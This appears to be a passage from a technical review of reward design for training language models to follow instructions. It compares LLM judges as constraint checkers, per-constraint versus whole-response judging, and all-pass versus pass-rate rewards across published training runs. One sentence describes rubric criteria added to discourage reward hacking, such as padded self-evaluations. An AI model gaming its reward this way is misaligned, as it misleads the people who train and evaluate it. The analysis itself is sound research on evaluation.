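Guessing would score about 50%, so the low figures probably come from ties, in which the checker gave both responses the same result and earned no credit. The judge did especially badly on keywords and lengths, perhaps because language models count poorly. Combining the two methods works best, but a score of 48.1% only weakly supports Peng and colleagues' conclusion that advanced models can check soft constraints reliably. The reference answers are also less reliable than expert labels, because GPT-4o synthesized the pairs. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) criticize benchmarks of this kind for lacking human verification.

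### Why accurate judges can still miss most violations

Most constraints in a typical response are satisfied, so a judge can be right most of the time by passing nearly everything. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), human annotators checked 653 constraints in responses to 141 instructions and marked 555 as satisfied, 33 as partly satisfied and 65 as violated. A judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right 85.0% of the time. Only three of the eleven judge setups tested did better, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%.

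These judges are still much better than one that passes everything. A fairer measure is F1, which is high for a label only if the judge finds most of the cases with that label and is usually right when it assigns the label. The best average F1 over the three labels was 0.637, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned on, while a judge that always answered "satisfied" would score about 0.31. The judges had most trouble with partly satisfied constraints, which they marked as satisfied more often than as partly satisfied. If the reward can only be 0 or 1, these cases are likely to become false passes.

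Wen and colleagues report F1 separately for satisfied and violated constraints, on 6,011 responses that 16 models wrote to 842 instructions:

| Judge | F1, satisfied constraints | F1, violated constraints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People (not those who made the labels) | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 |

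About 75% of these constraints were satisfied, so a judge that marked every constraint as satisfied would get an F1 of roughly 0.85 in the middle column, the same as Qwen3-32B. The judges differ far more in the right-hand column, where none of them matches people. The judges did better on numerical and format constraints than on style and role-play situations.

Judges can also be too strict. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, had models write one answer that satisfied a given constraint and another that deliberately violated it. All four judges recognized violations more easily than compliance. Deliberate violations are probably more obvious than the near misses a model produces when it tries to comply, and training mostly yields near misses. The judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were far too strict with research plans. They agreed with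 89–98% of the human verdicts that a plan violated a criterion, but with only 22–49% of the verdicts that it satisfied one. The rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers therefore both need measuring for each judge and kind of task.

### Joint and separate judging

Zeng and colleagues found that judges caught many more violations when they judged each constraint separately. On soft constraints, the three open-weight judges caught 24 to 34 percentage points more violations, and Gemini-2.5-Pro caught 11 points more. Qwen3-32B's false-pass rate on these constraints fell from 79% to 45%. They also found that judges got worse as instructions gained constraints. Going from one soft constraint to two lowered "precision" by 2.5 points and the share of violations caught by 5.6. They conclude that assessing several constraints at once makes a judge less accurate.

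The paper doesn't specify whether joint judging returned a verdict for every constraint or one for the whole response. If it returned one for the whole response, the two methods measured different things, and some of the improvement may come from that difference.

Ren and colleagues found a much smaller difference for QwQ-32B. They prepared 50 groups of responses to instructions with four constraints and 50 for instructions with five. Each group contained a response that met one constraint, another that met two, and so on up to all of them. They ranked the responses by the judge's scores and used Kendall's tau to measure how well that ranking matched a human one. Without ties, tau is the share of pairs of responses in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, here multiplied by 100.

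| Checker | Tau, four constraints | Tau, five constraints | Time, four constraints | Time, five constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B, per constraint | 78.0 | 74.8 | 25.3 s | 37.1 s |
| QwQ-32B, per instruction | 76.7 | 73.2 | 23.0 s | 35.7 s |
| IF-Verifier-7B (Peng and colleagues' small judge) | 58.7 | 61.2 | 5.2 s | 7.4 s |
| Ren and colleagues' 7B classifier | 62.7 | 61.2 | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |

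If there were no ties, QwQ-32B's advantage when judging per constraint would be about two more correctly ordered pairs out of 300, and four out of 500. But Ren and colleagues describe the per-instruction score as all-pass, meaning a response passes only if it meets every constraint, and this would produce many ties. With the usual correction for ties, a judge that correctly passed only the best of five responses would get a tau of 63. If it also wrongly passed the second-best, its tau would rise to 77. Tau is therefore a poor measure of false passes when the judge gives one yes or no for the whole instruction. Surprisingly, judging per constraint took only 4–10% longer. Running the separate calls in parallel would explain this.

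Other evidence is mixed. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites a study of essay scoring and instruction following in which separate calls tended to bring judges' assessments closer to people's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares the two methods on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. Joint judging was 1.4 points more accurate with a Gemini model as the judge and 0.5 points less accurate with Luna, a difference that could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues write that they used joint judging because earlier work had shown it to be cheaper and better for reasoning models. They found that judges did worse on instructions with more constraints. Lee and colleagues, however, found that most judges were least consistent across repeated runs when there were only two constraints.

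Judging constraints in separate calls is probably worth the extra calls for judges like Qwen3-32B, but the large gains that Zeng and colleagues report may not carry over to stronger models. Giving the judge a checklist may matter more than splitting that checklist into separate calls. In Wen and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B ranked responses with a tau of 0.36 (on a scale up to 1) when it had the checklist, and about 0.18 when it compared whole responses without one.

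### Training a checker

Two groups trained their own checkers. Ren and colleagues wanted a fast checker that needed no human labels. They built each instruction by adding one constraint at a time and had a model respond at every stage. The response written just after they added a constraint became an example of satisfying it, and the response from the stage before became an example of violating it. Suppose the building manager's request already has a word limit, and they add "Keep the tone friendly". They label the new announcement 1 for friendliness and the previous one 0. The classifier learned to predict these labels from the response and the constraint.

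Some of these pseudo-labels must be wrong, since the earlier announcement may have been friendly anyway. Three students checked them by ranking 50 groups of five responses by how well they met the constraints. Their rankings matched the order in which the constraints had been added, with a tau of 94. This supports the order but not every label, because a lower-ranked response can still have a friendly tone. As a more direct test of the labels, Ren and colleagues labeled the training data by hand and trained another classifier on those labels. It reached 86.1% accuracy on held-out data, against 85.3% for the original. Using pseudo-labels therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, but both classifiers still get about one verdict in seven wrong.

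He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, used expert labels instead. Experts judged whether a response met each criterion in a rubric and wrote down their reasons. He and colleagues first trained Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these evaluations, using about 5,000 prompts. They then applied reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding the model for the share of criteria on which it agreed with the expert. On held-out data, its F1 rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and to 0.728 after the second. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without special training. It is unclear whether this F1 refers to satisfied criteria, violated ones or an average of both. Wen and colleagues' results show that this choice can change the same judge's score by 0.2 or more, so 0.728 is comparable only with the other scores in the same test.

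### How checking errors reach the reward

A false pass gives a flawed response too much reward, and a wrongful rejection gives a good response too little. Let $f$ be the probability of passing a violated constraint, $w$ the probability of rejecting a satisfied one, and $n$ the number of constraints. If the errors are independent, the expected difference in reward between a perfect response and one with a single violation is:

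$$\text{all-pass: } (1-w)^{n-1}(1-w-f) \qquad\qquad \text{pass-rate: } \frac{1-w-f}{n}$$

The table shows this calculation for five constraints. The 45% matches Qwen3-32B's false-pass rate on soft constraints under separate judging, and the 5% is only an illustration.

| | No errors | 45% false passes | 45% false passes, 5% wrongful rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-pass, perfect response | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
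| All-pass, one violation | 0 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| All-pass, difference | 1 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Pass-rate, perfect response | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Pass-rate, one violation | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Pass-rate, difference | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If false passes are the only judging errors, they shrink the difference in reward between the two kinds of response by the same proportion under both rewards. With joint judging and 79% false passes, the difference would fall to 0.21 under the all-pass reward and 0.04 under the constraint-level reward. The all-pass difference is five times as large, but GRPO's normalization cancels that benefit in a group with only these two kinds of response.

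The pass-rate reward is not much better than the all-pass reward at telling a perfect response from one with a single violation. Wrongful rejections lower the all-pass reward more, since one is enough to reduce a perfect response's reward to 0, and with ten constraints a perfect response would keep only 0.60 on average. But the pass-rate reward has a smaller gap between the two responses, which a single error can also close. With both kinds of error, the all-pass reward ranks the perfect response higher 49% of the time, ties the two 43% of the time and reverses them 8% of the time. The figures for the pass-rate reward are 51%, 39% and 9%.

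The rewards differ more on responses with several violations. If the judge passes 45% of violated constraints and never rejects a satisfied one, a response that breaks three of five constraints has an expected pass-rate reward of 0.67 instead of 0.40. Its expected all-pass reward is only 0.09, because the judge would have to miss all three violations. False passes also make the all-pass reward less sparse. Responses with one, two and three violations get full reward 45%, 20% and 9% of the time, so a response with fewer violations gets a higher reward on average, even if no response in the group is perfect.

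These figures may be too optimistic. If Zeng and colleagues' "precision" is accuracy, Qwen3-32B wrongly rejected at least 11% of the satisfied hard constraints. At that rate, if errors were independent, a response that satisfied five such constraints would receive an average all-pass reward of only 0.56. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning gave the wrong label for 17% of constraints in Lee and colleagues' test, but its verdict varied on only 5% across five runs with random sampling, so most of its mistakes were probably consistent. Random errors tend to cancel out over many responses, whereas consistent false passes reward the same violation every time it appears.

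Asking several judges, or the same judge several times, can't remove errors common to all the answers. Majority voting over five runs raised the tau of one judge, GLM-4.6, from 0.42 to 0.48 in Wen and colleagues' tests. But in *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying the rubrics made judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people.

### A better checker need not train a better model

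QwQ-32B agreed with human rankings more than Ren and colleagues' small classifier did, but the model trained with the classifier beat the one trained with QwQ-32B's whole-instruction verdicts on two of three benchmarks. Agreement with people is therefore not enough to predict the outcome of training. The result doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant, because the two rewards also differ in how often they give partial credit.

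Wen and colleagues tested a simpler use of judges, choosing the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. Gemini-3-Flash ranked responses much better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their benchmark (a tau of 0.57 versus 0.09), but the responses it chose satisfied 85.1% of the constraints, compared with 80.7% for Qwen's choices. Training could reduce or enlarge this difference, since it uses the judge's scores thousands of times and changes the model after each batch.

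Those changes also make the original accuracy figures out of date. Zeng and colleagues measured their checkers on responses from a model before they trained it, and Wen and colleagues found that judges do worse on responses from stronger models. A checker may therefore make more mistakes late in training, when violations are rarer and harder to spot.

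## Training runs comparing all-pass and pass-rate rewards

Three groups have directly compared the two rewards for instruction following by training the same model twice on the same instructions and changing only the reward. Their results disagree. Zhang, Yao and colleagues got slightly better models with the pass-rate reward, while He and colleagues got a clearly better model with the all-pass reward. Yamashita and colleagues found almost no difference in two experiments but a large one in a third, in which the model also had to solve math problems.

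The papers use different names for the same two rewards. The all-pass reward appears as RL-IR, GRPO-All and "all-or-nothing", and the pass-rate reward as RL-CR, GRPO-Rate and "fractional rubric reward". *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), a paper on rewarding individual words within a response, calls them All-or-Nothing and Constraint Satisfaction Rate. All three groups test their models by the share of requests in which every constraint is satisfied, which is also the condition for earning the all-pass reward.

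### Three small models on seven benchmarks

Zhang, Yao and colleagues ran the all-pass and pass-rate rewards as baselines for a new method that reuses partly successful responses. They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on 16,969 instructions with at least five constraints each and an average of 7.2. Programs checked the hard constraints, which made up about 62% of the total. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the soft constraints in both training and testing. The runs with each reward used the same learning rate, eight responses per instruction and five passes through the data.

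| Model | IFEval: before training | IFEval: all-pass | IFEval: pass-rate | CFBench: before training | CFBench: all-pass | CFBench: pass-rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 67.5 | 69.8 | 68.5 |

Across all seven benchmarks, models trained with the pass-rate reward scored higher than those trained with the all-pass reward in 17 of 21 comparisons, and their average lead over all 21 was 0.7 points. Two of the four losses were on CFBench. The largest lead was 2.8 points, for Qwen3-4B on IFBench, which is about eight of that benchmark's 294 prompts. This IFBench tests models on unfamiliar hard constraints and is different from Peng and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, which tests checkers.

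The choice of reward affected scores less than training itself did. All-pass training raised scores by an average of 2.6 points over the untrained models. This average excludes MulDimIF, a benchmark whose training set was part of the training data. Scores on MulDimIF rose by 20 to 40 points.

The pass-rate reward won 17 of 21 comparisons, but these are in effect only three comparisons, one per model. The seven scores for each model come from the same pair of training runs, and a lucky run can raise all seven. Zhang, Yao and colleagues averaged every score over five evaluation runs, which evens out luck in the sampled responses but not in training, and they mention no repeated training runs. The pass-rate reward did better on average for all three models. If the two rewards were equally good, one of them would still win all three comparisons a quarter of the time, whereas a split at least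 as lopsided as 17 to 4 in 21 independent comparisons would occur less than 1% of the time.

The paper attributes the weakness of the all-pass reward to its sparsity. If this is right, the weakest model should gain the most from partial credit. But Llama-3.2-3B, which started with the lowest score on all seven benchmarks, gained an average of 0.6 points from switching to the pass-rate reward, while the other two models each gained 0.8.

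The training algorithm may be one reason. Under GRPO, a group in which every response fails provides no signal. The original version of Reinforce++ compares each reward with those of the whole batch, so training still makes the responses in such a group less likely, though this doesn't show the model what to write instead.

The results differ more by type of benchmark than by model. On the three benchmarks that contain only hard constraints (IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF), the pass-rate reward led to higher scores in all nine comparisons, by 1.3 points on average. On the four that include soft constraints, it led to higher scores in eight of twelve, by an average of 0.3 points. Perhaps partial credit helps less when a judge assigns it. But a lenient judge in the tests would also make a real difference between two models look smaller, so these scores can't show whether the smaller gain comes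 from training or testing.

### Repeated runs with hard constraints

Of the three groups, only Yamashita and colleagues report how much the results vary between training runs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one of the models above, with GRPO for 400 steps on two sets of hard constraints, three times with each reward. Prompts in the first set, IFM5, have one to five constraints. The second, MulDimIF, sorts its prompts into four difficulty levels, from one or two constraints at level 1 to between four and eight at level 4. The table gives the share of test prompts with every constraint satisfied, as a mean and standard deviation over the three runs.

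| Test prompts | Before training | All-pass | Pass-rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFM5, 1 constraint | 56.1 | 90.7 ± 0.4 | 90.1 ± 0.6 |
| IFM5, 2 constraints | 29.9 | 65.9 ± 0.5 | 66.0 ± 2.7 |
| IFM5, 3 constraints | 18.5 | 45.8 ± 1.1 | 48.7 ± 2.3 |
| IFM5, 4 constraints | 7.4 | 28.6 ± 1.1 | 28.8 ± 2.4 |
| IFM5, 5 constraints | 3.7 | 19.8 ± 2.6 | 20.5 ± 1.1 |
| **IFM5, overall** | 27.1 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 57.1 ± 1.7 |
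| MulDimIF, level 1 | 85.3 | 95.3 ± 0.3 | 95.2 ± 0.7 |
| MulDimIF, level 2 | 63.7 | 89.7 ± 0.3 | 89.2 ± 0.8 |
| MulDimIF, level 3 | 48.0 | 85.3 ± 0.3 | 86.6 ± 1.3 |
| MulDimIF, level 4 | 32.3 | 83.0 ± 1.5 | 85.6 ± 2.4 |
| **MulDimIF, overall** | 57.3 | 88.3 ± 0.2 | 89.1 ± 1.0 |

Models trained with the pass-rate reward score 0.7 points higher on IFM5 and 0.8 points higher on MulDimIF than models trained with the all-pass reward, but chance could easily produce either gap. With only three runs per reward, a rough 95% interval for the difference is −3 to +4 points on IFM5 and −2 to +3 on MulDimIF. The experiment therefore shows that neither reward is better by a wide margin, but not that they are equally good. The prompts with one constraint give some idea of the noise, because the two rewards are identical on them. The 0.6-point gap on those prompts must come from luck or from training on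 the other prompts.

The gap on MulDimIF does agree with the earlier study. Zhang, Yao and colleagues started from the same model, measured the same 57.3% on MulDimIF before training, and found the pass-rate reward ahead by 0.7 points (79.0 against 78.3). Their final scores are about ten points lower, probably because they trained on different data. Together, the two small leads are only slightly stronger evidence for the pass-rate reward than one alone.

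These runs also test the sparsity argument more strictly. Before training, the pass-rate reward gave a signal in nearly three times as many IFM5 groups as the all-pass reward did. On MulDimIF, it gave a signal in 74.8% of groups, compared with 43.0% for the all-pass reward. Neither advantage made a measurable difference to the final model.

The mix of prompts may explain this, because about half of the IFM5 training prompts have only one or two constraints, and responses to these often earn the all-pass reward. The same types of constraint recur in prompts with more constraints, so a model can learn them from the simpler prompts. With the all-pass reward, the share of five-constraint prompts on which the model met every constraint rose from 3.7% to 19.8%, though hardly any responses to such prompts could have earned a reward at the start.

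If the sparsity of the all-pass reward still did some harm, the harm should appear on the hardest prompts. This may be happening on MulDimIF, where the two rewards perform equally at level 1 and the pass-rate reward leads by 2.6 points at level 4. On IFM5, however, the pass-rate reward's lead is largest with three constraints and mostly disappears with four and five. With only three runs per reward, even the largest of these gaps could be due to chance.

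### When one requirement is much harder than the others

The third experiment gave a very different result. MathIF is a benchmark of math problems that come with one to three hard constraints, such as avoiding commas or writing everything in lowercase. Yamashita and colleagues added constraints of the same kinds to other math problems and trained Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, on 20,823 of the resulting prompts. Both rewards treated the correct answer as one more requirement. With $a$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $n$ constraints, the rewards were:

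$$R_{\text{all-pass}} = a\prod_{k=1}^{n} r_k \qquad\qquad R_{\text{pass-rate}} = \frac{a + \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k}{n+1}$$

They trained and tested the model in two modes. With thinking enabled, it writes out its reasoning in a separate segment before it answers.

| Mode | Reward | All constraints met (%) | Correct answer (%) | Both (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No thinking | before training | 31.2 | 13.8 | 5.7 |
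| No thinking | all-pass | 55.7 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| No thinking | pass-rate | 76.0 | 27.1 | 19.3 |
| Thinking | before training | 25.2 | 25.0 | 6.2 |
| Thinking | all-pass | 41.9 | 27.1 | 22.6 |
| Thinking | pass-rate | 70.5 | 38.8 | 30.7 |

Yamashita and colleagues report no spread for these scores, and they mention a single seed in a note to their training curves for MathIF, so each row probably comes from one run.

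When the models answered without thinking, the pass-rate model met all the constraints 20 percentage points more often than the all-pass model but solved fewer problems. These effects roughly cancelled out. Of the 420 test problems, the all-pass model solved about 85 while meeting all the constraints, and the pass-rate model about 81.

The weights derived earlier predict this trade-off. On prompts with one constraint, the untrained model got the math right 15.0% of the time and met the constraint 56.4% of the time. If the two are independent, the all-pass reward puts a weight of 0.564 on the math and 0.150 on the constraint, almost four times as much on the math. The pass-rate reward weights the two equally, and with three constraints the math gets only a quarter of the total weight. Under the all-pass reward, a response that meets every constraint but gets the math wrong earns nothing, and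 about six in seven responses got the math wrong at the start of training.

The 20-point gap in constraint following is therefore poor evidence about instructions that contain only constraints. Under the all-pass reward on MathIF, the model got credit for following a constraint only if it also solved the problem, whereas many IFM5 prompts let it practice a constraint by itself.

With thinking enabled, the all-pass model did worse on everything, including the math, probably because it often failed to finish. If a response never closes its thinking segment, the scoring rules mark the answer and every constraint as failed, and the scores suggest that this was common. The all-pass model met every constraint in 41.9% of its responses, and its average share of constraints met was 46.5%. Partly successful responses account for the 4.6-point difference. Since no prompt has more than three constraints,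 each of these responses meets between a third and two-thirds of them, so they make up between 7% and 14% of all responses. The remaining 44% to 51% met no constraints. The same calculation gives 3% to 16% for the pass-rate model, and at most 16% for the all-pass model without thinking.

The pass-rate reward encourages a model to finish its response, because a model that stops thinking in time and satisfies the constraints receives partial credit even if its answer is wrong. The all-pass reward gives that response the same score as one that never finishes. This difference may account for much of the pass-rate reward's eight-point lead on the joint score, although Yamashita and colleagues don't report how many responses were unfinished.

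### A large model with long rubrics

He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick, which is far larger than the other models discussed here, with a procedure they call RIFL. Contractors wrote the prompts, one fine-tuned model turned each prompt into a rubric, and another, the verifier, checked the response against each criterion separately. Every rubric also included two criteria to discourage cheating. These required that the response not contain oddities such as long self-evaluations and not break off mid-sentence.

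The test was AdvancedIF, a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with human-written rubrics. It has three categories: single requests with many requirements (7.4 criteria on average), conversations in which earlier instructions still apply (6.1), and conversations governed by a system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model (9.8). OpenAI's o3-mini judged the responses. The hybrid reward in the table is the mean of the other two.

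| Reward | Single requests | Multi-turn | System prompt | Average as printed | Average recalculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| All-pass | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Pass-rate | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 | 52.8 |

He et al. conclude that the all-pass reward is better than the pass-rate reward, with the hybrid in between. Their table doesn't fully support this ranking. It gives the hybrid's average as 55.7, but the three scores average 52.8, which would put the hybrid last. The pass-rate reward also scores highest in the multi-turn category, by eight points, although it leaves the model almost 11 points worse on single requests than it was before training.

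Both oddities may be misprints. Every other model in the paper, trained or not, scores higher on single requests than on multi-turn conversations. If the pass-rate model's scores in these two categories were swapped, the correct scores are 64.4 on single requests and 49.8 on multi-turn conversations, and its average does not change. The hybrid's printed average, 55.7, is identical to its score on single requests, so one of the two may be a copying error. If the average is right, the single-request score should be 64.3. These corrections are guesses, but with both of them the hybrid scores between the other two rewards in two categories and almost the same as the pass-rate reward in the third, as one would expect of a mixture.

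The estimated effect of the choice of reward depends on whether the two scores were swapped. The average counts the three categories equally, although 736 of the 1,645 conversations are multi-turn. If every conversation counted equally, the all-pass reward would lead either way, by 2.0 points with the scores as printed and by 5.0 with the two swapped. The pass-rate reward's apparent strength in multi-turn conversations is too doubtful to rely on.

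He and colleagues describe this comparison as preliminary, and report one score per reward with no spread between runs.

### The same comparison in programming

Programming offers more evidence, because testing a program also produces a list of zeros and ones. Li and colleagues trained three models with each reward for 768 steps on 3,521 programming problems, then tested them on 403 new ones. An attempt solves a problem only if it passes every test. In the table, "one attempt" is the share of problems that a single attempt solves, and "16 attempts" is the share that at least one of 16 attempts solves.

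| Model | Algorithm | One attempt: all-pass | One attempt: pass-rate | 16 attempts: all-pass | 16 attempts: pass-rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

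With one attempt, the two rewards produce nearly equal scores, except on Qwen3-4B. With 16 attempts, the all-pass reward scores higher in every comparison, but only by about two points. In the first row, the all-pass model solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate model didn't, and the reverse was true for eight. If either model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of these 23 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur about a fifth of the time. Li and colleagues don't mention repeated training runs.

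In Li and colleagues' GRPO runs, the pass-rate model improved faster at first, but the all-pass model then caught up, so a comparison that stops early could favor the pass-rate reward because of a lead that would disappear with more training. The early lead was much weaker under RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division enlarges the advantages of partly correct programs while fully correct ones are rare. They also trained a model with the pass-rate reward for the first 256 steps and the all-pass reward after that. It ended at 40.6% with one attempt, the same as with the all-pass reward alone.

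Yamashita and colleagues found similarly small differences in programming. They ran GRPO three times with each reward on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. A 0.6B model solved 41.5% of the problems with the all-pass reward and 42.5% with the pass-rate reward, and a 4B model solved 66.5% and 66.6%. With Reinforce++, the all-pass reward did slightly better for both models.

### Why the results disagree

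Several differences between the studies could explain why the all-pass reward did better in only one of them. The last column gives the pass-rate model's score minus the all-pass model's, so a negative number means the all-pass model scored higher.

| Experiment | Success before training (%) | Requirements per training prompt | Checker in training | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
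| Zhang, Yao and colleagues, mean of seven benchmarks | 42, 53 and 61 (three models) | 7.2 on average | programs and a judge | +0.6 to +0.8 |
| IFM5 | 27 | 1 to 5 | programs | +0.7 |
| MulDimIF | 57 | 1 to 8 | programs | +0.8 |
| MathIF, no thinking | 6 | 2 to 4, with the answer | programs | −0.9 |
| MathIF, thinking | 6 | 2 to 4, with the answer | programs | +8.1 |
| AdvancedIF | 51 | not given (6 to 10 in the test) | trained judge | −4.5 |

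One of the two explanations that He and colleagues offer for their result is that the all-pass reward matches the test, which also requires a response to meet every criterion. This match can't explain why the studies disagree, because it is also present in the other experiments, where the all-pass reward gained no clear advantage from it. If the match mattered much, training with each reward should also give the better score on that reward's own measure, and that doesn't happen either. On MathIF without thinking, the pass-rate model led both in the average share of constraints met (86.0% against 74.3%) and in the share of responses that met them all. On MBPP, the 4B model trained with the all-pass reward passed a slightly larger share of individual tests than the one trained with the pass-rate reward (71.5% against 71.2%).

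The strength of the starting model doesn't explain the conflicting results either. A stronger model satisfies every constraint more often, so the all-pass reward becomes less sparse and should do better as the starting score rises. But the models tested on MulDimIF and AdvancedIF started at similar levels, and their results were opposite. The two MathIF runs also started at almost the same level, yet they differ by nine points. Llama 4 Maverick may still have benefited from its size, which the starting score doesn't capture, and nobody has run the comparison on another model that large.

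Rubric length alone doesn't determine which reward works better. Long rubrics should hurt the all-pass reward, since each added criterion makes full success rarer, but that reward won in the experiment that probably had the longest rubrics. The pass-rate reward came out slightly ahead in the experiment by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, whose training instructions were about as long as the AdvancedIF rubrics.

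He and colleagues also suggest that the fractional reward is noisier because their verifier makes mistakes on individual criteria. The all-pass reward uses the same verdicts, but the mistakes affect the two rewards to different degrees. If two responses each violate three of ten criteria, they should get equal scores under either reward. A judge that misses 45% of violations at random and makes no other mistakes will still give them different pass rates about 69% of the time, and GRPO will then favor one although neither is better. Under the all-pass reward, their scores differ only when the judge misses all three violations in one response but not in the other, which happens about 17% of the time.

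Random differences like these mainly slow learning, but consistent mistakes can teach the model the wrong behavior under either reward. A faulty rubric would instead put the all-pass reward at a disadvantage. The rubric-writing model matched human rubrics with an F1 of 0.79, so it sometimes added criteria that an expert would not have. If no response can meet one of the criteria, every response gets an all-pass reward of zero.

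The pattern across experiments fits the noise explanation. The all-pass reward had no real advantage when programs did all the checking. When a judge checked some constraints, the pass-rate reward's lead was smaller on the benchmarks that included soft constraints. The all-pass reward did better in the experiment where a judge checked everything, but that experiment also used a much larger model, machine-written rubrics and long conversations, any of which could explain the result.

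The remaining explanation is chance, which the published numbers can't rule out. On IFM5, the standard deviation between training runs was 0.8 points for the all-pass reward and 1.7 for the pass-rate reward. If He and colleagues' runs varied by the same amounts, the difference between one run with each reward would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, including the error from the limited size of their test. A gap of 4.5 points or more in either direction would occur about one time in twelve even if the rewards were equally good. This estimate is rough because nobody knows how much training runs of Llama 4 Maverick vary.

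The data therefore suggest that the reward's match with the test, the starting score and rubric length are not enough to explain the results, but they cannot separate judge noise from chance or from the peculiarities of one large model. Repeating the AdvancedIF comparison with several seeds would test for chance. To test for noise, researchers could train with each reward twice on the same hard constraints, checked once by programs and once by a judge.

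## Training runs comparing separate judgements with one overall judgement

In the training runs described so far, a checker returned a result for every constraint, and only the formula for combining those results changed. "Instruction-level reward" can also mean that a judge or reward model looks at the whole response and returns a single verdict or score. Experiments have differed on whether training with separate judgements or one overall judgement produces the better model. Much of this disagreement can be traced to whether the overall judge had a list of criteria and whether it could give partial credit.

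### Five reward sources for the same model

Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with five sources of reward. One of them, a preference reward model, learns from pairs of responses in which one is better and then gives any response a single score. All three columns show the share of requests with every constraint satisfied. FollowBench starts from a simple instruction and adds one constraint at each of five levels.

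| Reward source | IFEval (loose) | CFBench | FollowBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| QwQ-32B, per constraint | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B, per instruction | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 69.1 | 41.0 | 41.6 |
| Preference reward model, 7B | 65.6 | 40.0 | 39.4 |
| Ren and colleagues' 7B classifier, per constraint | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

With QwQ-32B as the judge, judging each constraint separately scored 2.6, 1.0 and 5.3 points higher than judging the whole instruction at once. The judge's size and skill can't explain this gap, but the runs differed in both the judging method and the reward. One run used joint judging with an all-pass reward, and the other used separate judging with a pass-rate reward.

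Ren and colleagues attribute the gap to the sparse all-pass reward, which is plausible with only five responses per group. But when other researchers changed only the reward formula, small models' average scores moved by less than a point on instructions made up entirely of constraints. Some of the gap may come from separate judgements being more accurate. A training run that multiplied the separate verdicts together would have shown how much.

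The two rewards also coincide on much of the training data. The full set of 20,000 prompts includes 6,430 math and science problems, which earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and 2,806 instructions with a single constraint, for which the average equals the all-pass verdict. If these runs used the full set, the formulas could give different rewards on only 54% of the prompts. Ren and colleagues mention no repeated runs, and chance could explain the IFEval gap, which amounts to about 14 of 541 prompts. The FollowBench gap is harder to attribute to chance.

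The other rows differ in more than the level of judging. Training with the 7B classifier produced a better model than training with the preference reward model of the same size, by 6.1, 2.0 and 9.7 points. But the two reward models were trained with different objectives and perhaps on different data, since Ren and colleagues don't describe the preference model's training data. Sparse rewards probably don't explain the preference model's weaker results, because it gives graded scores and responses rarely tie. However, it ranked responses to five-constraint instructions less accurately than the classifier did.

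IF-Verifier-7B ranked those responses as accurately as the classifier did, but the model trained with it scored 2.6, 1.0 and 7.5 points lower than the one trained with the classifier. These gaps are similar to those between the two QwQ-32B runs. If IF-Verifier also gave a single verdict for all constraints, as in *VERIF*, this is a second hint that single verdicts make a poorer reward.

### Checklists against overall scores

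Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, tested separate judgments on requests from real users. To make a checklist for the water announcement with their method, several small models would first draft the announcement. A 72B model would then read the drafts and list the ways a response could fail as yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the notice give the start and end times?", each with a weight from 0 to 100. They made checklists for 130,000 requests this way and added a question to each on whether the response stays on topic and suits the context.

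The same 72B model scores each response on one question at a time, from 0 to 100. Viswanathan and colleagues sample 25 scores per question and average them. If a short program can answer the question exactly, they average its result (0 or 100) with the model's average score. The response's final score is the weighted mean of its scores on all the questions.

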